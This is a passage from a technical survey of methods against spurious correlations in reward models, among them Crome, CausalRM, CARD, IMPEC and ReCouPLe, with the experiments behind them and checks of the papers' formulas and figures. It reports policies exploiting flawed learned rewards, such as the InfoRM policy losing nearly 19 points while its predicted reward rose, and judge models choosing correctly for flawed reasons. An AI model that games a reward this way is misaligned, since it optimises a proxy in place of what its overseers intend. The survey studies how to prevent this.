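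2. It rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair.
3. The method takes two answers, pairs them with an unrelated question, and labels the result a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in style should not affect the reward.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. Crome keeps those on which this model is wrong or uncertain and trains the final model on them together with the original comparisons.

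With $\Delta$ as the difference in reward between the two answers and $\sigma$ as the logistic function, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if both answers have the same reward and 1.13 if their rewards differ by 2. The ties therefore penalise any reward for length or formatting that remains when the question is irrelevant. The paper prints the opposite sign before the tie term, which would push the rewards of tied answers apart and contradicts the paper's description.

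In the paper's theoretical analysis, the error in the learned weights grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The analysis assumes perfect rewrites, a simple form of reward, and spurious attributes that don't change when a causal one does. The last assumption often fails in real text, since a clearer or more complete answer usually has a different length. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge such side effects, and the tied pairs should counteract them because those pairs include the rewritten answers.

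Crome improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A Bradley-Terry reward model built on one 9-billion-parameter base model scored 79.1 per cent with ordinary training, 83.5 with RRM (an earlier data-augmentation method) and 85.5 with Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety questions, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 3.3 points. A different type of reward model, which judges both answers together, scored 81.2, 82.5 and 87.8 respectively.

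The team also tested this second type on 23 changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, and Crome beat RRM on 21 of them. Crome had not trained on these changes, so the result is better evidence than the RewardBench scores against reliance on style. But the new training pairs contain knowledge from the language model that wrote them. When the researchers replaced that model with a weaker one, Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

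Nobody has to list the spurious attributes, but the language model's list of causal attributes effectively determines what counts as quality. If that list leaves out something people care about, such as a kind tone, the added preference pairs contain no examples of its value. The tie labels also reflect the researchers' judgement, because a person might still prefer the more polite of two irrelevant answers.

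### CausalRM: splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses only the ordinary comparisons. It compresses the embedding of each answer into two shorter lists of numbers, $z^c$ for causal factors and $z^{nc}$ for non-causal ones, and computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. The loss has five parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{KL}}^{nc} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}$$

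$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each list can hold. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing the original embedding from both lists, which stops the method from discarding information. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of a network that learns to predict the preferences from $z^{nc}$. Gradient reversal, as in the Adversarial model above, makes this prediction harder so that $z^{nc}$ loses any information about the labels.

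The method assumes that features that help predict the labels are causal and the rest are not. Causal confusion is the case where this assumption fails. If large boxes are always red, colour predicts the labels perfectly. The adversarial term then drives colour out of $z^{nc}$, and the reconstruction term favours keeping it in $z^c$, where it can affect the reward. The limit on information in $z^c$ may force out one of two redundant features, but nothing in the loss makes the method keep size instead of colour. The method doesn't need anyone to name the spurious attributes, but which ones it removes depends on the correlations in the training data.

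CausalRM nevertheless did well in experiments. On mathematics data from sources not used in training, its accuracy was 85.6 per cent, compared with 83.0 for an ordinary reward model. For dialogue, the figures were 62.3 and 59.7. With the planted prefix, its accuracy on test pairs from the original dataset fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model. The training loss does not explain this robustness, because the prefix was an excellent predictor of the training labels. Much of it may come from limiting the information in the representation, since accuracy fell by only 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that has such a limit but does not divide the representation into two parts.

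The policies trained on these reward models differed much more than one would expect from the accuracy figures. The table gives averages on mathematics problems from the sources used in training.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Problems the trained policy solved |
|---|---|---|
| (Policy before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
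| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than 2 points below the ordinary model in accuracy, but the policy lost almost 19 points when optimised against it. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of problems solved. This matches the reward misidentification in the robot tasks, although the reward model was much less accurate here. The paper suggests that sensitivity to length plausibly contributed, since the baseline models tended to give longer solutions lower rewards. That evidence is only a correlation across different solutions. Unlike Fein and colleagues, the researchers did not lengthen a solution while keeping its content fixed.

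### Recovering the variables that carry no bias

*Debiasing Reward Models* proposes CARD, a method with a mathematical guarantee. Besides the comparisons, CARD needs a label $S$ for the suspected bias in each text, such as its length or whether it contains a certain phrase. The researchers choose this label, so they decide directly what counts as spurious.

CARD first trains a network to compress each text into two sets of hidden variables, $Z_C$ and $Z_S$, and to reconstruct the text from them. The loss is

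$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}} + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(Z_C, S)$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the hidden variables close to a distribution that may depend on $S$. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence, so the last term pushes $Z_C$ to contain no information about the bias. CARD then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model that receives only $Z_C$.

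The paper proves that, with unlimited data, this kind of model recovers all the information in the true bias-free variables and nothing else. The proof requires that a text fully determines its hidden variables and that any pattern involving the spurious ones becomes more or less common as $S$ changes. Two values of $S$ are enough. In simulated data that met these assumptions, the recovered and true variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

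The guarantee depends on the paper's definition of "bias-free" as statistically independent of $S$. Suppose $S$ is the colour of the box. If large boxes are usually red, size also depends on $S$, so the method assigns it to the spurious variables and the reward model loses the feature that people care about. The same would happen to completeness if $S$ were length and complete answers tended to be longer. CARD therefore works best when the bias is unrelated to real quality, which is rarely true of length.

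The experiments used planted cues. The table shows each reward model's lowest accuracy as the researchers varied the association between cue and label in the test data.

| Reward model | Phrase "Yes, you are right" | Colour and size in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With a penalty for depending on the cue | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

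CARD was the only method that clearly beat random scores on both cues, though an accuracy of 0.60 is still low for judging whether a review is positive. In an additional test on the shoe reviews, a reward model that received both $Z_C$ and $Z_S$ reached 0.55 at worst, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model, so most of the improvement came from the new representation of the text rather than from separating the variables. Separating the variables had a larger effect on a direct measure of bias, which averaged 0.42 with both sets of variables and 0.15 with $Z_C$ alone.

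## Better-chosen comparisons and stated reasons as remedies

The methods for language models change the training loss or add artificial pairs. Two other remedies change the labeller's task. In one, the experimenter picks pairs for which competing explanations of the labeller's preferences imply different choices. In the other, the labeller also states the reason for each choice. If causal confusion arises because the comparisons fit several explanations, either remedy should make it rarer, so experiments with them also test whether missing information is the cause.

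### A benchmark with planted cues

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six tasks in small grid worlds. Each task has a cue that accompanies success in the training data but does not cause it.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reach a goal cell in an empty grid | Still water |
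| Dynamic Obstacles | Reach the goal while obstacles appear at random | Still water |
| Lava | Reach the goal through a gap in a row of lava | Still water |
| Lava-Position | The same, with a goal that can move | The goal's usual location |
| Go to Door | Stand next to the right one of four doors | The right door is usually in the upper wall |
| Fetch | Pick up a key and ignore another object | Keys are usually yellow |

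In the first three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Most recorded agents go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three tasks, the cue holds in 90 per cent of the training environments and is uninformative in the test environments.

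The trajectories come from an almost random policy, an expert and a policy in between. Chen and colleagues limited low-return trajectories to 10 per cent of the data, because people who run real systems try to avoid serious failures. Trajectories in which the agent stops in the wrong place separate still water from the goal, but they usually have low returns, so the limit makes the problem harder.

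### Sorting trajectories into a ranked list

Their algorithm, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), chooses whole trajectories to rank instead of single pairs to compare. It repeats four steps.

1. It trains a Bayesian neural network on the labels collected so far. Such a network has a bell-curve distribution for every weight, and ten random draws from these distributions give ten reward functions that are all plausible given the labels.
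2. It selects the trajectory whose place in a ranked list would reveal most about the weights.
3. The labeller compares this trajectory with members of the list until its place is clear. Trajectories that the labeller finds equally good share a place.
4. The algorithm derives a label for the new trajectory against every other one in the list, and adds these labels to the training data.

For the second step, let $k$ be a possible place in the list and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ the sampled sets of weights. The information gain is approximately

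$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P(k \mid \theta_i)\,\log\frac{P(k \mid \theta_i)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(k \mid \theta_j)}$$

This is the mutual information between the reward weights and the trajectory's place in the ranking. It is large if each sampled reward function predicts a definite place but the functions disagree about which one. To estimate $P(k \mid \theta)$, IMPEC multiplies the probability that the trajectory loses to its neighbour above by the probability that it beats its neighbour below.

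The third step works like a binary search. Each comparison halves the remaining positions for the new trajectory, so a list of 16 takes about four comparisons. IMPEC often takes fewer because it starts with the two list members whose predicted rewards are closest to one standard deviation above and below the prediction for the new trajectory.

A full ranked list of 30 trajectories yields up to 435 pairwise labels. By the formula for orderings, these carry at most 108 bits, and the derived labels add no information beyond the labeller's answers. If one wrong answer misplaces a trajectory, the labels derived from its position can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues kept errors rare and name sensitivity to such errors as a limitation.

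### Results on the six tasks

Every method was limited to 300 questions, or 600 in Lava-Position and Go to Door. IMPEC used 150 of the 300, or 400 of the 600, on random pairs and the rest on ranking. The baseline used only random pairs. Two other methods also chose pairs actively, one by information gain and the other by volume removal, a criterion designed for linear rewards. The table shows the mean true return of the trained policies over five seeds.

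| Task | Random pairs | Pairwise information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p-value, IMPEC against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

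In Lava, IMPEC raised the mean return from 8.70 to 17.65 and reduced the standard deviation from 12.83 to 1.97. The methods differed mainly in how often a run failed completely because the reward model had learned the cue. With five seeds, one or two failures change the mean a great deal, so the statistical support is weak. Only the Lava-Position result has a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for six tests would raise it to about 0.06.

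All the methods did badly in Go to Door, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. The returns alone can't show whether the reward models had learned to favour the upper wall or the reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find a good policy.

In a larger test with 25 seeds per variant, a run counted as a failure if it ended with a return of 10 or less. IMPEC failed in 2 runs and the baseline in 6. Without derived labels, IMPEC failed in 3 runs. That is not a clear difference, which fits the calculation that these labels contain no new information. With randomly chosen trajectories, it failed in 4. Without the ranked list, the algorithm becomes the ordinary information gain method, and it failed in 6 runs, as often as the baseline.

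The baseline also improved with more data, but some runs still failed with 900 random pairs, and the results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe these amounts as six and ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only its 150 initial pairs. In total questions to the labeller, the amounts are three and five times IMPEC's. This improvement with more random pairs is expected when some of the trajectories contradict the cue.

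### Why choosing single pairs rarely helped

Neither of the two pairwise methods was reliably better than random pairs. Chen and colleagues note that the methods consider each pair on its own and not the resulting ranking. This may explain the result, but several other weaknesses could also have contributed.

Volume removal can favour pairs that teach nothing. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, define the volume that an answer removes as one minus its probability, averaged over the reward functions still under consideration. If the learner expects the first option to win with probability $p$, the expected volume removed is

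$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. Two nearly identical trajectories also reach that maximum, although comparing them reveals almost nothing about the reward.

Information gain avoids this mistake, but it can only identify useful comparisons when the sampled reward functions disagree about them. In the two-feature example, ten models with weights starting from zero would all end with the same weights and make the same wrong prediction about a large blue box and a small red one. The estimated information gain for that pair would then be zero, even though labeling it would correct the models.

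Finally, a method that selects comparisons from existing recordings is limited to what those recordings contain. If every large box in the data is red, the method can't include a large blue box in a comparison. Collecting new behaviour can fill such gaps, but in the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, 50 rounds of new trajectories and labels did not produce good policies.

The ranked list may have helped because it concentrates questions on the most informative trajectories. On Lava-Position, 600 questions produced 791 labelled pairs among 405 trajectories with IMPEC, compared with 594 distinct pairs among 538 trajectories with the baseline. Informative trajectories therefore appeared in more comparisons, but the experiments don't test this effect separately.

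### Asking which feature mattered

The other remedy is to ask for more than a choice. Basu and colleagues had a simulated car drive in two different ways and asked people which they preferred and which feature contributed most to the difference. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars, and position in the lane. They modelled the second answer as

$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta_f\,|d_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(\beta\,\theta_i\,|d_i|)}$$

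where $d_f$ is the difference between the options in feature $f$, $\theta_f$ is its weight, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the answers are. (As printed, the formula makes people unlikely to name a feature they dislike, because its weight is negative. A later formula in the paper takes the absolute value of the whole product.)

For the large red box and the small blue one, suppose the size model has weights of 2 on size and 0 on colour, the colour model has 0 on size and 2 on colour, and $\beta = 1$. The answer "size" then has probability 0.88 under the size model and 0.12 under the colour model. The choice between the boxes gave the learner no evidence about which model was right, but the answer "size" multiplies the odds in favour of the size model by about seven.

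In simulations with up to 40 questions, the combined questions led to better rewards than comparisons alone, whether the answers were perfect or noisy. The advantage shrank when Basu and colleagues made the feature answers less reliable, and when those answers were completely random, the method did about as well as comparisons alone. Random answers scatter over all the features and largely cancel out. The simulations did not include a person who always names the same wrong feature.

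Letting simulated users skip the feature question when they were unsure also helped. For one true reward, the probability that the learner assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the algorithm also accounted for skipping in choosing its questions, this probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, the criterion for choosing questions, worked poorly with this user model.

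Asking about features may also improve the comparisons themselves. In a small pilot study, the estimated reliability of people's choices, $\beta$ in the logistic formula, was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without. However, the algorithm picked different pairs in the two conditions, and with feature questions it favoured pairs that differed in only a few features. Such pairs are easier to judge, and they also make it easier to tell the features' effects apart.

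Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 questions of each type. When they saw the driving that each learned reward produced, they chose the version trained with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. The study judged the final behaviour by people's own preferences, but it did not introduce a spurious correlation, so it shows faster learning but does not show protection against a distractor.

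### Features that the rater does not mention

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that if someone explains a choice by naming certain features, the other features did not matter. Their method swaps the values of those other features between the two options and keeps the label. For example, if a rater prefers a large red box to a small blue one "because of its size", the method adds the comparison missing from the data, in which a large blue box beats a small red one.

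One explanation can produce many new pairs. If the rater names one of six features, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five. This resembles Crome's altered text pairs, but here the rater decides which features are irrelevant, and only for the values in that pair. Peng and colleagues considered but rejected the stronger assumption that an unmentioned feature never matters.

The method also asks for a preference on each feature separately ("Do you prefer the colour of A or B?"). The loss is $(1-\beta)$ times the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus $\beta$ times the same loss applied to the individual features, with $\beta = 0.5$ in the experiments. The method requires the reward to be a sum over known features.

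In a simulated task of judging mushrooms by six features, the combined method needed the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward. Its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered and the other five were distractors. It also beat plain comparisons in a flight-booking task, where the language model GPT-4 turned real people's descriptions of what they were looking for into lists of relevant features.

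Thirty-six online participants judged mushrooms, 12 with each type of question, and the results matched the simulations. But the researchers had given them a reward function and taught them to calculate scores with it. The participants could read the right reasons off a sheet, so the study did not test whether people know their own reasons. Those who answered feature-by-feature questions took longer and reported more difficulty than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who also wrote descriptions had the most to do, yet they neither took longer nor reported more difficulty than the comparison-only group. With 12 people in each group, this may be because the groups contained different people.

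A feature can affect a rater's choice even if the rater doesn't mention it. Suppose size adds 2 points to the reward gap between two boxes and sturdiness adds 1, but the rater mentions only size. The true gap is 3 for the original pair and 1 after swapping the boxes' sturdiness. The method gives both pairs the same label, which pushes the weight for sturdiness towards zero. People usually name the main reason for a choice, so this error will tend to remove minor causes along with the distractors.

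### Reasons in free text

These methods need a list of features that people can understand, but ReCouPLe, by Hwang and colleagues, does not. It accepts a short written reason for each choice and represents trajectories, tasks and reasons as vectors in the same space.

A neural network turns a trajectory $\tau$ into an embedding $\phi(\tau)$. A language model that stays unchanged during training turns the task description into a vector $g$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is the inner product $r = \phi(\tau)^{\top} g$. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory embedding into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

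$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The reward splits in the same way into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}^{\top} g$, which the reason explains, and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp}^{\top} g$, which covers everything else. Let $\Delta_{\parallel}$ and $\Delta_{\perp}$ be the amounts by which the preferred trajectory leads in each part, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The reason loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with only the first part:

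$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_{\parallel})$$

A second loss discourages the remainder from explaining the choice. It comes in two variants, an equality constraint (EC) and an inequality constraint (IC):

$$L_{\text{eq}} = \Delta_{\perp}^2, \qquad L_{\text{ineq}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_{\parallel} - \Delta_{\perp}) - \log\sigma(\Delta_{\parallel} + \Delta_{\perp})$$

The second term of the inequality loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.

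If the preferred trajectory leads by 2 in the reason's part and by 0.5 in the rest, the equality loss is 0.25. The inequality loss is 0.28, but it would be 0.25 without any difference in the rest, so that difference adds only 0.03. The equality variant is therefore much stricter about such differences. It suits data in which a few recurring reasons determine every preference. Hwang and colleagues recommend the inequality variant when trajectories also differ in legitimate ways that the reason does not mention.

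The last component is the ratio regulariser:

$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{|r_{\parallel}|}{|r_{\parallel}| + |r_{\perp}| + \epsilon} - \alpha\right)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The regulariser penalises the reason's part of the reward once it exceeds a share $\alpha$ of the total. Without this penalty, the network could satisfy the equality constraint by moving the whole reward into that part. The full loss is a weighted sum of the reason loss, the regulariser and one of the two consistency losses.

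Even with a written reason, the network must still learn which trajectories belong along the reason's direction. The language model supplies the direction for "the cube is larger", but it was given no data on the robot's cubes. If large cubes were red in every task, a network that placed red cubes along this direction would achieve the same loss as one that placed large cubes there. Hwang and colleagues' training tasks partly rule this out, because the reason stays the same while the distractor, color, varies: the larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others.

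### Cubes with swapped colours

In the experiment, a simulated robot arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes on a table. In the training data, the larger cube is always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. A program chose the trajectory with the larger cube and gave the same reason every time. The test pairs swap the colours. The results table shows accuracy on these pairs for the picking task, averaged over three seeds.

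| Reward model | States, 2 tasks | States, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, picking only | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Bradley-Terry, all tasks | 0.600 | 0.707 | 0.167 | 0.533 |
| Extra loss for the reason | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.960 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.433 | 0.960 |

With states, the reward model received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers, while with images it had to infer them from pixels. The ordinary model chose the wrong cube five times out of six with images because it had learned to rely on colour. ReCouPLe-EC raised accuracy from 0.540 to 0.820 with states and from 0.167 to 0.707 with images.

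The second row shows how much of the improvement comes from variation between tasks. With images, training on four tasks instead of two raised the accuracy of a model without reasons from 0.167 to 0.533. Adding reasons on the same four tasks raised it further to 0.960. All the models with reasons trained on several tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much reasons would help if the correlation were the same everywhere.

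The third row is an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method. It adds a loss that makes the preferred trajectory score higher along the reason's direction, but it doesn't limit the rest of the reward. With states, it barely outperformed the model without reasons. Removing the consistency loss from ReCouPLe similarly reduced average accuracy on swapped pairs in two tasks from 0.872 to 0.726. Most of the improvement therefore came from the assumption that whatever the reason leaves out did not decide the choice.

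### Fewer reasons and more labels

A labeller doesn't have to explain every choice. On swapped picking pairs, ReCouPLe-EC reached 0.783 with reasons for a quarter of the 1,000 pairs per task, and 0.820 with reasons for all of them. It scored lower, 0.767, with reasons for half the pairs, so the differences between these settings are probably noise.

Additional comparisons helped more when they came with reasons. The next table gives accuracy on swapped picking pairs with states and two tasks.

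| Pairs per task | Bradley-Terry, all tasks | Extra loss for the reason | ReCouPLe-EC | ReCouPLe-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.573 | 0.540 | 0.733 | 0.547 |
| 500 | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.820 | 0.580 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| 2,000 | 0.693 | 0.760 | 0.913 | 0.793 |

ReCouPLe-EC did better with 200 pairs and their reasons than the model without reasons did with 2,000 pairs. This supports the view that the ordinary labels lacked a particular kind of information and were not simply too few.

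Hwang and colleagues also trained policies on the learned rewards, using recorded behaviour of mixed quality. In the environments with swapped colours, policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained on the other models' rewards. The advantage was clearest in the picking and pulling tasks.

### Where reasons did not help

The gains were uneven. With state inputs and four tasks, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.860 on swapped pulling pairs, slightly below the ordinary single-task model (0.867) and clearly below the model trained on all tasks without reasons (0.907). For pushing, the ordinary model already scored 0.987, so there was little confusion to remove. With state inputs, the inequality variant was often no better than a model without reasons.

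Reasons such as a firmer grip or getting past a wall made for more variety in another set of tasks, in which a robot arm moves a puck. Hwang and colleagues trained the models on three of these tasks and tested them on a fourth, for which they collected no comparisons. Accuracy on the fourth task was 0.663 for the equality variant and 0.627 for the other, compared with 0.547 without reasons. On one of the training tasks, pushing the puck past a wall, both variants did worse than the model without reasons (0.843 and 0.823 against 0.893).

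In a further test, the background colour indicated the preferred trajectory during training, with opposite colours in two tasks. When the colours switched, the model without reasons was right in 37 per cent of pairs on one task and 23 per cent on the other. The equality variant was right in 71 and 76 per cent, and the inequality variant in 79 and 90 per cent. The inequality variant was designed for cases like this, where the trajectories differ in several legitimate ways.

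All the reasons were synthetic. In the puck tasks, a program had access to each true-reward component's contribution to the preferred trajectory's lead. It drew one component at random, favouring larger contributions, and supplied a prepared sentence for it. If three components contributed 3, 1 and −1, it would choose the first 87 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent. Real people may know much less about why they made a choice.

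### Written critiques of chatbot answers

Language model developers have begun to use reasons written by people. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding the right choice, but with only two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason.

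To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues compared the models' critiques with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26 per cent of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34 per cent and a smaller model trained as a judge for 44 per cent. Correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare in mathematics problems, where guessing rarely succeeds. A language model decided whether each critique matched the human one, and the team had checked this scoring method on only 49 examples.

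Their method gives no reward for a wrong choice, 1 for a correct choice, and a bonus if the critique also makes the same main points as the human one. Most datasets contain no human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus where they are missing. Without this second model, mixing data with and without critiques gave worse results than ignoring the critiques. ReCouPLe did not have this problem when three quarters of its reasons were missing.

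The paper reports that critiques raised the average accuracy of a reward model with 7 billion parameters on seven tests from 61.6 to 64.8 per cent. However, the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4, which makes the gain 1.8 points rather than 3.2. Policies trained on the two reward models differed more. Language models acting as judges preferred the answers of the policy trained with critiques in 52 per cent of cases and the other policy's answers in 39 per cent, even though the preferred policy's answers were shorter.

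These results show that critiques are a useful training signal, but not that the model's choice depends on its critique. A model could learn to write critiques like people's and still choose answers by length. Altered answers like those Bharadwaj and colleagues used could test whether the choice depends on the critique.

### Whether people know their own reasons

All these methods assume that stated reasons are mostly true, which psychologists have doubted for decades. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. A labeller influenced by screen layout would probably not mention it either.

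Wu had 50 online participants make the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Each chose the better answer in 20 pairs and had to justify about half of the choices. For four of these justifications, Wu secretly showed the participant the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Participants did not object in 91 per cent of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

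The experiment shows that people can readily produce reasons for a choice they did not make, but not that their reasons for real choices are false. Some justifications referred to the answer the participant had originally chosen, and some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Many of the pairs were also hard to decide between. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, so they may have had no strong preference to explain.

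For some questions there may be no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

People report what influenced their choices much more accurately when the features are explicit. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that varied in nine listed attributes, then asked how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers also estimated each attribute's weight from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

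Participants could have guessed their weights by looking back at their own choices. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurate estimates. These observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the participants knew something about their choices that observers could not see.

These results are more encouraging for feature questions like those of Basu and colleagues than for free-text reasons. The attributes were on the screen, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and participants' ratings of their own insight did not predict it, so a developer can't identify reliable explainers by asking people how well they understand their choices.

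The effect of false reasons depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If labellers sometimes name the wrong feature at random, the errors partly cancel out, as in Basu and colleagues' simulations. If labellers prefer red boxes without noticing and always give "size" as their reason, ReCouPLe would train the reward on size and treat the preference for red as something to suppress. That could be an improvement if the labellers would disown the preference on reflection, but the reward would no longer model what they choose. Hwang and colleagues varied the wording of their reasons with 16 paraphrases per task without harming the equality variant, but they did not test false reasons.

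An experimenter can use comparisons to check a labeller's stated reason. If a labeller says they chose by size, the experimenter can show them a large blue box and a small red one, the pair that Peng and colleagues' method would have labelled automatically. The size model and the colour model predict opposite choices for this pair, so a few such questions would expose a labeller who says "size" but chooses by colour.
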